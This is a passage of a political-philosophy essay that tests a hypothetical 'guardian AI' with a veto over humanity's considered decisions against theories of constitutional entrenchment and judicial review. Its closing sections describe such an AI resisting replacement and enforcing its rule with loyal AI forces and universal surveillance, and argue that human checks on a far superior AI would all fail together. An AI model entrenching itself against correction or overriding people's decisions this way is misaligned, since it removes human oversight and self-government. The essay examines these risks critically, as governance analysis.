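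Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791) makes a similar argument, calling the desire to govern "beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. In 1793, France's revolutionary National Convention wrote the principle into a constitution. Under Article 28 of its *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen*, a people may always change its constitution, and "One generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." Voters ratified the constitution, but the government suspended it during the war, and it had never taken effect when a new one replaced it in 1795.

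Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in a letter published as *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, that each renewal would create factions, and that the country might be left without a government if renewal failed. He also argued that if ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over who should own it.

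Madison also challenged the principle itself. Even if nature gives the earth to the living, he argued, the dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Debts can also benefit people not yet born, as when a country borrows to fight off a conqueror. He therefore thought one generation could pass obligations to the next as long as the burdens did not exceed the benefits.

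By this standard, a guardian that had prevented a catastrophe would have some claim on later generations. Its defenders could argue that survival is worth more than anything it might forbid. But the same argument would give anyone who saved a person's life a permanent right to command that person. Protecting people from war also does not justify blocking their considered decisions, which is a separate act.

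Madison's other answer was that people who live under an established constitution without objecting may count as having tacitly assented to it. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because nobody born after its adoption would have agreed to it. Tacit assent could support a guardian for a long time, but in his account only while people express no dissent. An 80% vote for something the guardian forbids looks like dissent, although people can oppose one of the guardian's decisions and still want to keep the guardian. Somebody would have to ask them whether it should keep its veto. Their silence would be weak evidence of consent if objecting could change nothing.

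A guardian's makers could not escape Jefferson's limit by storing their will in a machine that never dies, because he calculated the limit from the deaths of the people who made the decision. A written constitution already outlives its authors. An AI that can interpret and enforce its makers' wishes gives those wishes more power after the makers die, but their deaths still count towards the limit. If the AI's copies counted as voters, most of the founding electorate might never die and the term would never end. But then the makers could extend their authority for ever by running enough copies.

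Longer human lives make Jefferson's limit harder to apply, because it falls when half of the adults who took part in a vote have died. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and there were equal numbers of adults at every age from 18, that would take 31 years. If nobody died, it would never happen. In Jefferson's society, whose size is constant, newcomers who had no say in the decision become half of the adult population on the same date that half of the original adults have died. In an adult population with no deaths that grew by 1% a year, newcomers would still outnumber the original voters after about 70 years. Jefferson wanted the living to govern themselves, so the date when newcomers become half of the adults seems truer to his purpose. By that measure, a guardian's mandate could expire even among people who live for ever.

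### Limits that keep a choice open

Article 28 is itself a rule for future generations, since it would stop any of them from binding its successors. Jefferson proposed a similar rule when he advised the French to declare in their constitution that not even the nation itself could borrow for more than 19 years. Both rules were meant to limit each generation so that the next would be free.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes based his defence of constitutions on limits of this kind. He compared them with the rules of grammar, which exclude some combinations of words but make it possible to say anything complicated. Similarly, a crowd cannot decide anything as a body until it has settled who may vote and how to count the votes, and no decision would stand if people could reopen those matters whenever they lost. By making the procedure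 hard to change, founders help their successors govern themselves, even if those successors are never irrational.

This version does not depend on treating later citizens as Ulysses under a spell. But it does not show that the rules must last for ever. Grammar changes over the centuries, and Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. People need to know the current rules, and they can know them even if the rules may change later.

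Waldron objects that choosing a procedure is not really precommitment, because a procedure leaves every outcome open, while Ulysses ruled one out by having himself tied to the mast. Grammar, similarly, does not stop a speaker from taking a vow of silence. So the need for a voting procedure does not by itself show that a people is barred from voting to give up voting.

The argument also needs the premise that later people have a claim to the same power. The 80% in Case A are imposing a vow of silence on people not yet born, who will never be able to break it, rather than taking one themselves. Jefferson's principle counts against this majority as well as against the guardian's makers. He wrote that there is "no umpire but the law of nature" between one generation and another. A guardian that blocked Case A would act as that umpire, and would leave later people with more choices than the majority's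 decision would.

In Case B, people can still give up the new practice later, so Holmes's argument gives the guardian no reason to refuse. The argument even counts against refusing, because an absolute veto would take the choice away from everyone who came later.

Holmes's argument distinguishes the two cases only if the guardian reads its rule narrowly, and almost any rule can be described as protecting the power to revise. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, discusses how the list of such rules can grow. It begins with the right to vote, then extends to free speech and freedom of association because voters need to hear one another. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that nobody can meaningfully exercise any right without security and enough to live on. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin adds that a majority's decisions bind only people whose interests the community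 takes seriously. Each addition is reasonable, but together they cover much of politics. A Moroccan royalist could add that only the king keeps the peace in which people can deliberate. India's Supreme Court reasoned similarly from democracy to judicial independence, and then to the judges' control over appointments.

Waldron also argues that a limit can be open to democratic objections even if it protects democracy. People disagree about what democracy requires, and whoever settles the disagreement has power over everyone else.

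A guardian's makers could reduce this problem by having it check whether, after a decision, people could still object to it, persuade others and reverse it. If a parliament cut spending on schools, voters might become less wise, but a later parliament could restore the money, so the guardian would have to allow the cut. It would also have to let people remove a king or change how they appoint judges. Abolishing elections would fail the test because people would have no lawful way to restore them. Case A fails more completely because the descendants could not even object.

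Some decisions would remain difficult for the guardian to judge. If humanity voted to stop having children, everyone alive could still object, but eventually nobody would be left to change course. Parents might also choose slightly more agreeable children in every generation, so that the capacity for dissent faded without any single decision destroying it. The makers could tell the guardian to allow doubtful cases, which would prevent many wrongful vetoes. But if it allowed one it should have vetoed, people might permanently lose the power to revise their decisions.

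Under the test, the guardian would also have no grounds for refusing to go if people voted to dismiss it, because they could still object, argue and vote the next day. The test is meant to exclude elastic claims, such as that the guardian's own survival protects the power to revise. The result is awkward, though, because a majority could dismiss the guardian and then adopt the decision in Case A, in two steps like Portugal's double revision.

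## Does the objection to judicial review apply to a guardian AI?

If later generations never agreed to a guardian's rule, its defenders need another reason for letting it overrule those generations. Courts that strike down laws also need such a reason, and American lawyers have argued for more than sixty years about whether courts have one.

### Bickel's objection

Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, stated the countermajoritarian objection in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). In a passage quoted by The American Prospect (2005), he wrote that when the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now". He knew that legislatures represent people imperfectly, but he still thought judicial review was a "deviant institution" in a democracy.

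Bickel nevertheless defended the Court, arguing that judges have the time, training and distance from daily politics to protect a society's enduring values, while legislators deal with immediate needs. He also advised judges to avoid deciding some cases so that public debate could continue. According to SCOTUSblog, he had disowned the book's core argument by the end of his career. Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, blames him for sending constitutional lawyers on a "misguided and impossible quest" to reconcile judicial review with democracy.

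The objection is stronger against a guardian than against a court, because in Cases A and B the guardian overrules the people themselves rather than their representatives. Bickel's defence of judges doesn't help the guardian, because it depends on judges having more time to think than politicians do. In these cases the people have had a century of deliberation to consider their enduring values.

### Waldron's four assumptions

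Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, turned the complaint into an argument with explicit conditions. His target is strong judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down. He has no quarrel with British courts, which can only declare that a statute conflicts with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do. His argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

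1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well, and the judges do not represent voters.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. They disagree persistently, and in good faith, about what those rights require.

Waldron argues that in such a society the legislature should have the last word on rights. He distinguishes between outcome-related reasons, which concern how likely a procedure is to reach the right answer, and process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the answer. For example, a passer-by might judge better than a parent whether a child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent.

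Waldron finds the outcome-related reasons inconclusive. Judges are less exposed to public anger than politicians, but they spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts. When the British House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, its members argued about the status of the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women, issues that he says get the least time in court. Courts can also violate rights by striking down laws that protect them, and he cites about 170 American labour laws that courts struck down between 1880 and 1935.

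The process-related reasons mostly favour legislatures. Waldron imagines a citizen who dislikes a decision and asks why these people got to make it. Legislators can answer that she had the same vote as everybody else in choosing them, while judges can answer only that politicians she helped to elect chose them. Judges also settle disagreements by majority vote, so on a court of nine, five can outvote four, although none of them represents anybody.

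A guardian AI could give her even less of an answer. At best, it could cite a worldwide vote held before she was born. Process-related reasons therefore count against its veto in both Case A and Case B.

A guardian's defenders would do better to argue from outcomes. Waldron concedes that if one institution were "clearly superior at determining what rights people really have", this would weigh very heavily in its favour, but he denies that courts are superior in this way. *In Defense of Judicial Review* argues that critics must also show that better decisions would not make up for the loss of democratic legitimacy. Defenders of a superhuman AI might claim a far larger advantage in judgment than the modest one that defenders of judges can claim.

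### Who votes and who is affected

The 20% who lose the vote in Case A are not its main victims, even though the case seems an obvious example of the tyranny of the majority. Waldron distinguishes people who are outvoted from people whose rights are at stake. Being outvoted is not tyranny by itself, since the majority may be right and may have taken everyone's interests into account. He worries about cases where the two groups coincide, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of black legislators. He expects this to be rare where most people take rights seriously. For example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them.

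The rights at stake in Case A belong to the descendants, none of whom can vote. Every democracy makes decisions for children, but children grow up and can change the law. The majority in Case A would prevent its descendants from ever wanting to change it. This differs from the ordinary disagreement about rights that Waldron has in mind, because one side cannot vote or seek to reverse the decision later.

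Waldron points out that judges may share the prejudices of a bad legislature, so even where his conditions fail, supporters of judicial review still have to show that it would improve matters. The same test applies to a guardian's veto. The veto passes in Case A because the guardian's rule happens to protect the people whom the vote leaves out.

Case B fits his four conditions. The vote is honest, the deliberation has been long, and people may disagree about the practice in good faith. His argument therefore applies fully, and the guardian should let the decision stand.

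He also mentions speculation that American legislators take rights less seriously because they know the courts are a backup, though he doesn't know how far this is true. A guardian might have the same effect on a long reflection. If voters expected it to block anything monstrous, they would have less reason to check whether a proposal was monstrous. Some of the 80% in Case A might have voted yes as a protest, expecting a veto.

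### Hamilton and the people's lasting will

The classic defence of judicial review is that judges serve the people. Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 78* (1788) that the people adopt a constitution and appoint legislators as their agents. On his account, an agent's act is void if it exceeds the agent's instructions, so judges who uphold the constitution over a conflicting statute enforce the people's intention over that of their agents. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its Lisbon judgment.

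Hamilton recognised that voters might support an unconstitutional law. He still wanted judges to resist it, because he thought such moods soon give way to "better information, and more deliberate reflection". In Cases A and B, the majority has already had a century of both. His argument therefore supports the majority, because the guardian would be enforcing the less informed decision against the more informed one.

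He also accepted that the people may alter or abolish their constitution. It binds them only until they change it by "some solemn and authoritative act", and an 80% vote after a hundred years of debate surely counts as one. At most, his argument would give the guardian a suspensive veto, which it could use to insist that people openly repeal the rule it guards before acting against it. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law similarly requires amendments to change the text expressly.

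Hamilton argued that courts are weak because they control neither the army nor the money. He thought they would gravely threaten liberty only if they united with the executive or the legislature. A guardian AI that enforces its own rulings would unite judicial and executive power in this way.

### Ackerman's two levels of politics

Bruce Ackerman's *We the People* (1991) improves on Hamilton's argument by explaining how a people can change its mind. Ackerman ranks the decisions a people makes in rare moments of broad agreement, after long public debate, above ordinary politics. Judges hold officials to the latest such decision until a new movement wins the same kind of support for a change.

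Ackerman counts the New Deal as one of these changes. In 1935 and 1936, the Supreme Court struck down several of President Franklin Roosevelt's main economic laws. Roosevelt then won re-election by a landslide, and in 1937 the Court began to uphold similar laws. On Ackerman's reading, the Court's resistance made the New Deal's supporters prove how deep their public support was, and the Court was then right to give way.

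He accepted an uncomfortable consequence of this view. If Americans, after a religious revival, amended the Constitution to establish Christianity and forbid the public worship of other gods, he thought judges would have to uphold the amendment. He would have liked to make the Bill of Rights unamendable, as the Germans had done with some of their principles, but the American people had never decided to do so.

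The votes in Cases A and B meet Ackerman's standard, so a guardian that followed his theory would have to accept both, even though Case A is at least as alarming as the amendment he imagined.

His theory and Hamilton's could still justify a guardian in the early years of a reflection. If a frightened majority voted in the tenth year to end the debate and act at once, the guardian could delay the decision until people had thought it through. But somebody must decide when they have thought enough. If the guardian decided this and always asked for more reflection, its suspensive veto would become absolute.

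### Ely's referee

John Hart Ely, another American legal scholar, wanted judges to protect the democratic process and leave the choice of values to voters. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he compared a judge to a referee, who penalises fouls but does not disallow a goal because the wrong team has scored. He thought judges should intervene when people in power block the channels of political change to stay in power, or when a majority, out of hostility or prejudice, denies a minority the consideration it gives everyone else.

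Alabama's electoral map is a good example of a blocked channel. By the early 1960s, the state's largest senate district had about 41 times as many people as its smallest, and the legislators who benefited had no reason to redraw the boundaries. In 1964, the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population. Voters could hardly have fixed the problem themselves, because the unequal districts kept them from winning a majority.

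Dorf (2005) calls Ely's book the most perceptive justification of the Supreme Court's work in that period. Waldron accepts that his argument does not hold where prejudice shuts a minority out of politics, though he still wants proof that judges would do better. Issacharoff's *Judicial Review in Troubled Times* (2019) also shifts attention from the rights of minorities to the structures of democratic government.

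Ely's defence applies well to a guardian AI. If a faction forges the count, deceives voters on a huge scale, takes the vote away from a region that opposes it, or seizes power by force, humanity has not reached the result by reflection. Blocking that result would therefore not override humanity's considered will.

Nobody cheats in either invented case, but Ely also asked how people who cannot vote are protected. Part of his answer was that lawmakers who have to live under a law themselves are more likely to treat outsiders fairly. In Case A, the voters take the ability to dissent only from their descendants and keep it themselves, and they close the channels of political change to everyone who comes later. On Ely's principles, a guardian could therefore block Case A without deciding whether a world free of disagreement would be happier. It would have to allow Case B, unless the new practice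 excluded somebody similarly.

Critics doubt that a referee can stay neutral. Dorf reports that Laurence Tribe and Ronald Dworkin, among others, found Ely's approach as dependent on controversial values as the approaches it was meant to replace. Burglars, for example, lose every vote on burglary, but Ely did not think courts should protect them, because people have a good reason to punish burglary. For much of the twentieth century, though, most people thought they had a good reason to punish gay sex too. A judge needs a view about the conduct itself to tell prejudice from fair disapproval.

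A guardian would have similar trouble with manipulation. A preacher may frighten his congregation, and an AI system may find the one argument that a particular voter cannot resist. Both are trying to persuade, so the guardian would need standards of fair persuasion to forbid one and allow the other. Its judgments about fairness would be harder to check than a vote count. The guardian could stay closest to Ely's purpose by acting only on clear cases, such as forged ballots, censorship and violence.

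### Dworkin and equal standing

Dworkin denied that majority rule is enough for democracy. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), as Waldron explains, he argued that a majority's decisions have authority only where people treat one another with equal concern and respect. If a gang of terrorists votes on what to do with a captive, the result does not bind the captive, even if he gets a vote. In Dworkin's view, certain rights secure each person's equal standing, so a court that correctly strikes down a law for violating them makes a country more democratic. A court that wrongly decides whether a law violates them makes the country less democratic, but so does a legislature that makes the same mistake. Dworkin concluded that democracy neither requires judges to have the last word nor forbids it.

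Waldron replies that this standard can mean two things. If majority decisions are legitimate only among people who understand one another's rights correctly, no country has ever had a legitimate government. If it is enough for people to take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work them out, a majority's decision can be legitimate even when it is wrong. He adds that excluding women from a decision-making body would treat them unfairly even when that body is deciding how democracy should work.

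On Dworkin's view, the guardian's veto in Case A is a gain for democracy, because people designed never to object do not have equal standing with the people who designed them. Its veto in Case B is a loss. His defence therefore works only if the guardian is right when it disagrees with people about their rights.

A guardian can be more accurate than the people overall and still be wrong in many of the cases where it disagrees with them. Suppose that a series of decisions each have one right answer. The people find it 90% of the time and the guardian 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The guardian is right and the people wrong in 9.5% of decisions (0.95 × 0.10), and the people are right and the guardian wrong in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). When they disagree, the guardian is right only about 68% of the time. If a century of reflection raised the people's accuracy to 95%, that figure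 would fall to 50%.

Dworkin also wanted judges to treat an abstract phrase such as "equal protection" as a moral principle and ask what it requires, even if the answer would have surprised its drafters. Someone who read a ban on murder this way could explain to the physician of 1600 why it did not cover heart transplants. A guardian that read its rule this way might allow the practice in Case B because it understood the rule's purpose better than the rule's makers did. But the rule in Case B is mistaken, and Dworkin's argument does not support a guardian that reads a mistaken rule correctly and enforces it.

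### Are there norms above the constitution?

For Hamilton and Ackerman, the people have final authority when they deliberately remake their constitution. After 1945, some German lawyers argued that even then the people must respect certain norms. That argument is the closest parallel in constitutional law to a guardian AI's power to veto what humanity has decided after careful deliberation.

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, set out the idea in a 1946 essay. He thought judges should normally apply a statute even if it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is. But if the injustice becomes intolerable, the statute must give way to justice. And if the statute's makers deliberately denied the equality at the core of justice, it was never law. This became known as Radbruch's formula.

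The jurist Otto Bachof extended the idea to constitutions in a 1951 Heidelberg lecture, "Unconstitutional Constitutional Norms?". He argued that even a provision in a country's original constitution could be invalid if it broke a higher law. An eternity clause restrains only the power to amend a constitution, but Bachof's higher law would also restrain constituent power, the power to make one.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court endorsed the principle in October 1951, in its Southwest State judgment on the merger that later produced Baden-Württemberg. It said that a higher law binds even the makers of a constitution, and that the Court may test written law against it. But the Court did not need this principle to decide the case. It struck down a federal statute extending the terms of state parliaments because the statute breached the Basic Law itself, and it let most of the merger plan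 go ahead.

In 1953, the Court considered a challenge to Article 117 of the original Basic Law. The article gave Parliament until 31 March 1953 to bring older laws into line with the equality of men and women, after which any conflicting laws lapsed. Parliament missed the deadline, which left much of family law unclear, and a court in Frankfurt suggested that this uncertainty breached a higher norm. The Court upheld Article 117. It said that a free and democratic constitution-maker was so unlikely to overstep the limits of justice that the possibility was almost purely theoretical.

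The Court has never annulled a provision of the original Basic Law on this ground. German courts have used Radbruch's formula in cases about dictatorships. In 1968, the Court relied on it to treat as void a 1941 Nazi decree that took German citizenship from Jews living abroad. In the 1990s, German courts drew on it in convicting East Germans over the killing of people who tried to cross the border. The judges did not override the considered decision of a free people in either situation.

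Latin American courts have come closer to doing so, with discouraging results. The Honduran judges who set aside the ban on re-election in 2015 appealed to human rights against their country's original constitution. In February 2016, Bolivians narrowly voted in a referendum against letting President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. In November 2017, Bolivia's constitutional tribunal let him run anyway, ruling that term limits violated the American Convention on Human Rights. The tribunal used a supposedly higher norm to override both the constitution and the referendum. Because the judges relied on a treaty, the rulings do not test Radbruch's idea of an unwritten higher law, but they show how an incumbent can benefit from an appeal to higher norms.

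South Africa is a happier example, though its court did not appeal to a higher law either. In 1996, an elected assembly adopted a new constitution by 421 votes to 2. The Constitutional Court refused to approve it because parts of it breached some of the 34 principles that political parties had negotiated during the transition from apartheid. The refusal only delayed the constitution, as the assembly revised the text and the Court approved it three months after refusing it.

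Even if Radbruch was right, his formula doesn't distinguish the two invented cases. Case A might well be intolerably unjust, but the guardian's makers would have thought the same of Case B. German judges applied the formula to regimes that had already fallen, so they could see what had happened. A guardian would have to apply it in advance, to people who had thought about the matter for longer than its makers had.

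### Dahl against the guardians

A defender could still say that the guardian knows better, a claim the American political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of his career answering. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, gives two chapters to guardianship, the idea that the people best qualified to rule should hold power. Equality by Lot (2014), a blog about choosing officials by lottery, describes the book as a careful critique of "guardian" bodies such as the Supreme Court. Dahl called courts with the final say on rights quasi guardians, because they rule on only some questions. Like Ely, he saw no conflict with democracy when judges protect rights that the democratic process needs. He objected to giving them the last word on other matters, and he doubted that they could resist a lasting majority for long, since politicians keep appointing new judges.

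Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, explains that supporters of guardianship must show both that the guardians know much better than other people what is good and how to achieve it, and that they are so devoted to the public good that it is safe to give them power. He answers the first claim by saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and compares guardians with physicians. It may be wise to follow a physician's advice, but that does not mean the physician should decide whether you have the treatment.

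He also thinks governing requires judgments that no science can settle. Preserving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and benefits for the old may burden the young. Evidence can show how large these effects are, but not how much of one good people should give up for another. On the second claim, he expects even wise and worthy guardians to abuse their power within a few years or generations.

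Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. People do differ in this way, but the differences are modest and hard to measure, and ambitious people exaggerate their own merits. A superhuman AI might be better than every human at anything we could measure. It would have no relatives to promote and no fortune to make, though its makers could have given it bad goals. Dahl's scepticism about human guardians therefore does not settle the question for a guardian AI.

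### Is moral knowledge like medical knowledge?

Superhuman knowledge would help with the facts. The majority in Case A believes that disagreement caused most of the misery in history. An AI that had studied every war and famine might be able to show that this is false. It might also predict that people who cannot object would fail to notice their own mistakes. The voters would have good reason to listen, but the guardian could tell them all this without a veto.

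Even if the majority has its facts right and the descendants would be happier, people would still have to decide whether it is wrong to create human beings who cannot dissent, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would settle this. Patients who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still find out how many of the surgeon's patients recover, and people can measure a chess program's skill by its wins. Nobody has a comparable test for moral skill, because people disagree about which answers are right.

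A guardian that condemned torture would only be agreeing with us, but if it condemned something we accept, we could not tell from its verdict whether it understood morality better than we did or had made a mistake. Yudkowsky's imagined Americans of 1800, for example, would have judged a guardian faulty if it approved of interracial marriage.

Hutchinson (2008) doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for knowing the correct answer to a dispute about rights. Without such grounds, he argues, claims about who reaches better outcomes depend on claims about fair procedure. Waldron, more cautiously, allows that there may be a truth about rights but thinks reasonable people can still deny it.

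How much a guardian could know also depends on what morality is. If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, a better mind might discover more of them, as it might in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof step by step from shared axioms, whereas moral arguments usually depend on judgments about particular cases, which people often dispute. If there are no moral truths, the guardian has no moral knowledge, and its veto only enforces its makers' preferences.

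A third possibility is that the right answer depends on what people would value after ideal reflection, as some philosophers believe. If so, a century of real reflection would be very good evidence of the answer. The guardian's prediction of the ideal result might still be more accurate than the conclusion people had reached, for example if they had overlooked an important argument early on. But the guardian could then point out the argument, and people could go back and consider it.

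A guardian AI would not need a veto if its reasons changed people's minds. If people understood the reasons and still disagreed, it would be hard to dismiss them as ignorant. The case is harder when no human can follow the reasons, because people could not then tell a correct veto from a mistaken one. Even if the guardian persuaded them, that would be weak evidence that it was right, since a mind so far above ours could probably persuade us of things that are false.

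The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that moral testimony has a further weakness. Someone who gives up meat only because a reliable friend says eating it is wrong may have a true belief, but she doesn't understand why it is true and may not know what to think about a slightly different case. People who obeyed a guardian's vetoes without understanding them would be in the same position, even if every veto was correct. This would be a poor result for a reflection meant to help humanity work out what it values.

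The appeal to superhuman moral knowledge is also hard to combine with a fixed rule. In both invented cases, the guardian applies a rule that its makers wrote, so the moral judgment is theirs. If the guardian had better moral knowledge than its makers, it would recognise in Case B that their rule was wrong and that it should not use its veto. The claim that the guardian knows best is therefore a reason to let it depart from its rule. But a guardian free to do so would no longer resemble an eternity clause. It would be closer to the philosopher-rulers of Plato's ideal city, and people would have to trust its wisdom instead of a text.

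## What changes when the guardian cannot be replaced or overruled?

A guardian AI will sometimes be wrong, whether it follows a text or its own wisdom. Courts are sometimes wrong too, and people tolerate this partly because a bad ruling rarely lasts forever. A constitutional state has several correction channels, or ways for people to undo a mistaken veto, but a guardian AI with overwhelming force might leave people with none.

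### Five ways to undo a ruling

1. The court changes its reading of the law. In 1940, the United States Supreme Court ruled by 8 to 1 that public schools could expel children who refused to salute the flag. In 1943, it ruled the opposite way by 6 to 3, after three justices had changed their minds and two new ones took the same side.
2. New judges replace the old ones. Franklin Roosevelt appointed five justices in his first two terms, which gave his economic laws a secure majority on the Court.
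3. Legislators or voters amend the constitution. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment authorised one in 1913.
4. The people adopt a new constitution, as Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows. Judges who relied on the old text then have nothing to apply.
5. Officials refuse to comply. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Congress banned it there anyway in 1862.

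An eternity clause is much less final than its name suggests, because it blocks only amendments. Germans who think their constitutional judges have misinterpreted the principle of human dignity cannot amend it, but they can still persuade the judges, wait for new ones or write a new constitution.

People can use the same channels to undo good rulings. Honduras's Congress replaced four judges in 2012, and the new judges later set aside the ban on presidential re-election. The channels are therefore worth having only if the mistakes people correct through them are more numerous, or at least more serious, than the mistakes people make through them.

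### How quickly do new judges arrive?

The best-known evidence on replacing judges comes from Dahl's 1957 paper *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, which examined the 78 cases in which the US Supreme Court had struck down federal legislation. Over the Court's history, a new justice had arrived every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term. At that rate, a majority of the nine seats becomes vacant in about nine years.

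Dahl wanted to know whether the Court had ever held out against a lasting national majority. Opinion polls did not exist for most of the period, so he treated the House, Senate and president that had passed a law as a rough stand-in for the majority. He looked at the 38 cases in which the Court had struck down a law within four years of its passage, when the politicians behind it were probably still in power. In the 23 cases that involved a major policy, Congress and the president eventually got their way 17 times. In the other six, by Dahl's account, the majority was breaking up, had lost interest in the policy or got part of what it wanted.

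The Court could still cause long delays. Congress outlawed child labour in 1916, and the Court struck the law down in 1918 by 5 to 4. Congress tried a tax instead, which the Court blocked in 1922. Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but it stalled in the states. Congress passed another law in 1938, and the Court accepted it in 1941. By then, none of the five justices from the 1918 majority was still serving, and the children who had been working in 1916 were adults.

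Dahl found few benefits to offset such delays. In the whole period he studied, the Court never struck down a federal law for violating the freedoms of speech, religion, press or assembly. It more often protected slaveholders, white people and employers at the expense of people with less power.

Later researchers have disputed how widely his conclusion applies. He left out rulings on state and local laws, and rulings that changed the effect of a federal statute by interpreting it. Casper (1976) argued in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* that these rulings, together with the Court's decisions after 1957, show that it has more influence on national policy than the earlier analysis suggested.

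Turnover has also slowed. According to Brookings' *Pack the Court?*, the median tenure of Supreme Court justices was between 11 and 15 years until the 1950s, while six of the seven appointed between 1981 and 1994 served more than 20. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each made only two appointments in two full terms. Luck matters more when vacancies are rare. Jimmy Carter made no appointments in his four years, as Balkinization (2022) points out, while Donald Trump made three in his first four. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* proposes moving justices to senior status after 18 years of active service.

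Cameron and Kastellec (2025), in *The Supreme Court*, estimated how long the effect of those three appointments might last. They simulated the Court's membership a thousand times up to the year 2100, using the justices' ages, the record of presidential elections and the assumption that justices try to retire under a president of their own party. The median justice was more likely to be conservative than liberal into the 2080s. A run of Democratic election victories and conservative departures could shorten that period, and they assumed that the rules on tenure would stay the same. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) rejects Dahl's view of the Court as "no longer defensible".

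These findings weaken Dahl's claim that a determined majority need wait only a few years. They also concern an unusual court, since almost no other country gives its highest judges unlimited life tenure. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has 16 judges who serve a single term of 12 years, so a new judge joins every nine months on average. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of them by two-thirds majorities. Under the *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court*, judges also retire at 68, but they stay until a successor takes over, so a deadlock over appointments can extend their time in office. Fixed terms make replacement more regular in Germany, but it is less useful to whichever party has just won an election because the two-thirds rule stops a narrow majority from filling the court with its allies.

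A majority that dislikes the Supreme Court does not always have to wait for vacancies. *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court Defying* discusses how politicians can respond more quickly to an extreme Court by taking cases out of its jurisdiction, adding seats or disobeying it. Hungary's government took cases out of its Constitutional Court's jurisdiction and added seats to that court.

### The same channels under a guardian

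Suppose a guardian AI has an absolute veto, a stored copy of its original self to interpret its rule, and enough force to defeat any opponent. Its makers could have designed it differently, but this version shows what happens to each channel when they make the guardian permanent.

A guardian might still change its reading of the rule after learning new facts, unless its checks against drift rejected the change. But a guardian that returns to its original state for every important decision would lose what it had learned each time, unlike the three justices who changed their minds between 1940 and 1943. Accidental drift could also change its reading, but would be no more likely to undo a wrong veto than a right one.

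A court can change when new judges think differently from the old ones, but replacing one copy of an AI guardian with another would change nothing, because both start with the same values. People could install a different AI only if the guardian let them, and it would have little reason to do so if it expected the new one to abandon its rule.

Writers disagree about how much death and succession have mattered to political change. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. This is presumably because coups, revolts and wars remove most dictators before ageing does, so the finding is less reassuring about a guardian with overwhelming force,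 which would be safe from those threats too.

The rule forbids its own amendment, so trying to amend it would fail. Humanity could adopt a new constitution instead, but a constitution takes effect only when the people who control weapons, facilities and budgets start to follow it. In the 1940s, French officials obeyed the new republic's constitution instead of the old republic's. A guardian that enforced its own rule would keep enforcing it, so the new constitution would only state what people wanted.

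When legal channels fail, people can still refuse to comply. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army commanders refused to have their soldiers fire on protesters trying to remove Sheikh Hasina, and her government fell. Every human ruler depends on people who might refuse like this. A guardian whose soldiers, police and engineers were AIs loyal to its rule would not depend on such people, so even a general strike would do it no serious harm. *AGI and Lock-in* calculates that such an institution could assign an AI to watch every person on Earth for a small fraction of a rich future economy's output, though it says much less surveillance would probably be enough.

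Its biggest doubt is about computer security, because a single attack might disable a very centralised system. A cyberattack would be a poor way to correct the guardian, because it gives power to whoever has the best hackers rather than to those who persuade the most people, as a vote does. The attackers might want to remove a veto that was protecting everybody else.

### Checks that fail together

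A guardian's makers might try to control it by giving a human assembly the right to overrule it. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, examines a design of this kind in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). The AI he imagines is far more capable than any human institution, has a limited mandate and at least tries to carry it out. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they decide at regular intervals whether to renew its authority. Formally, this AI has far less power than a guardian with an absolute veto.

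Rost compares it with a central bank. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can check the bank in several separate ways. The bank publishes its reasoning, its governor has to answer questions in the legislature, and politicians can appoint somebody else when the governor's term ends. If the published reasoning is hard to follow, the questions and the appointment still work as checks, because anybody can see whether inflation has stayed near its target.

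Rost argues that these checks would stop being independent with a radically superior AI. Overseers could not tell whether its published reasoning was sound, whether its answers were honest or whether its results justified removing it, because all three tasks require them to judge its performance for themselves. The AI might also have shaped the measures they used to judge it. The gap in ability would therefore disable all the checks at once.

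If, for example, three independent checks each miss a serious mistake 10% of the time, all three miss it in one case out of a thousand. But if all three depend on the same ability, and overseers lack it in 10% of cases, the mistake gets through in one case out of ten. Adding more checks of the same kind would not help.

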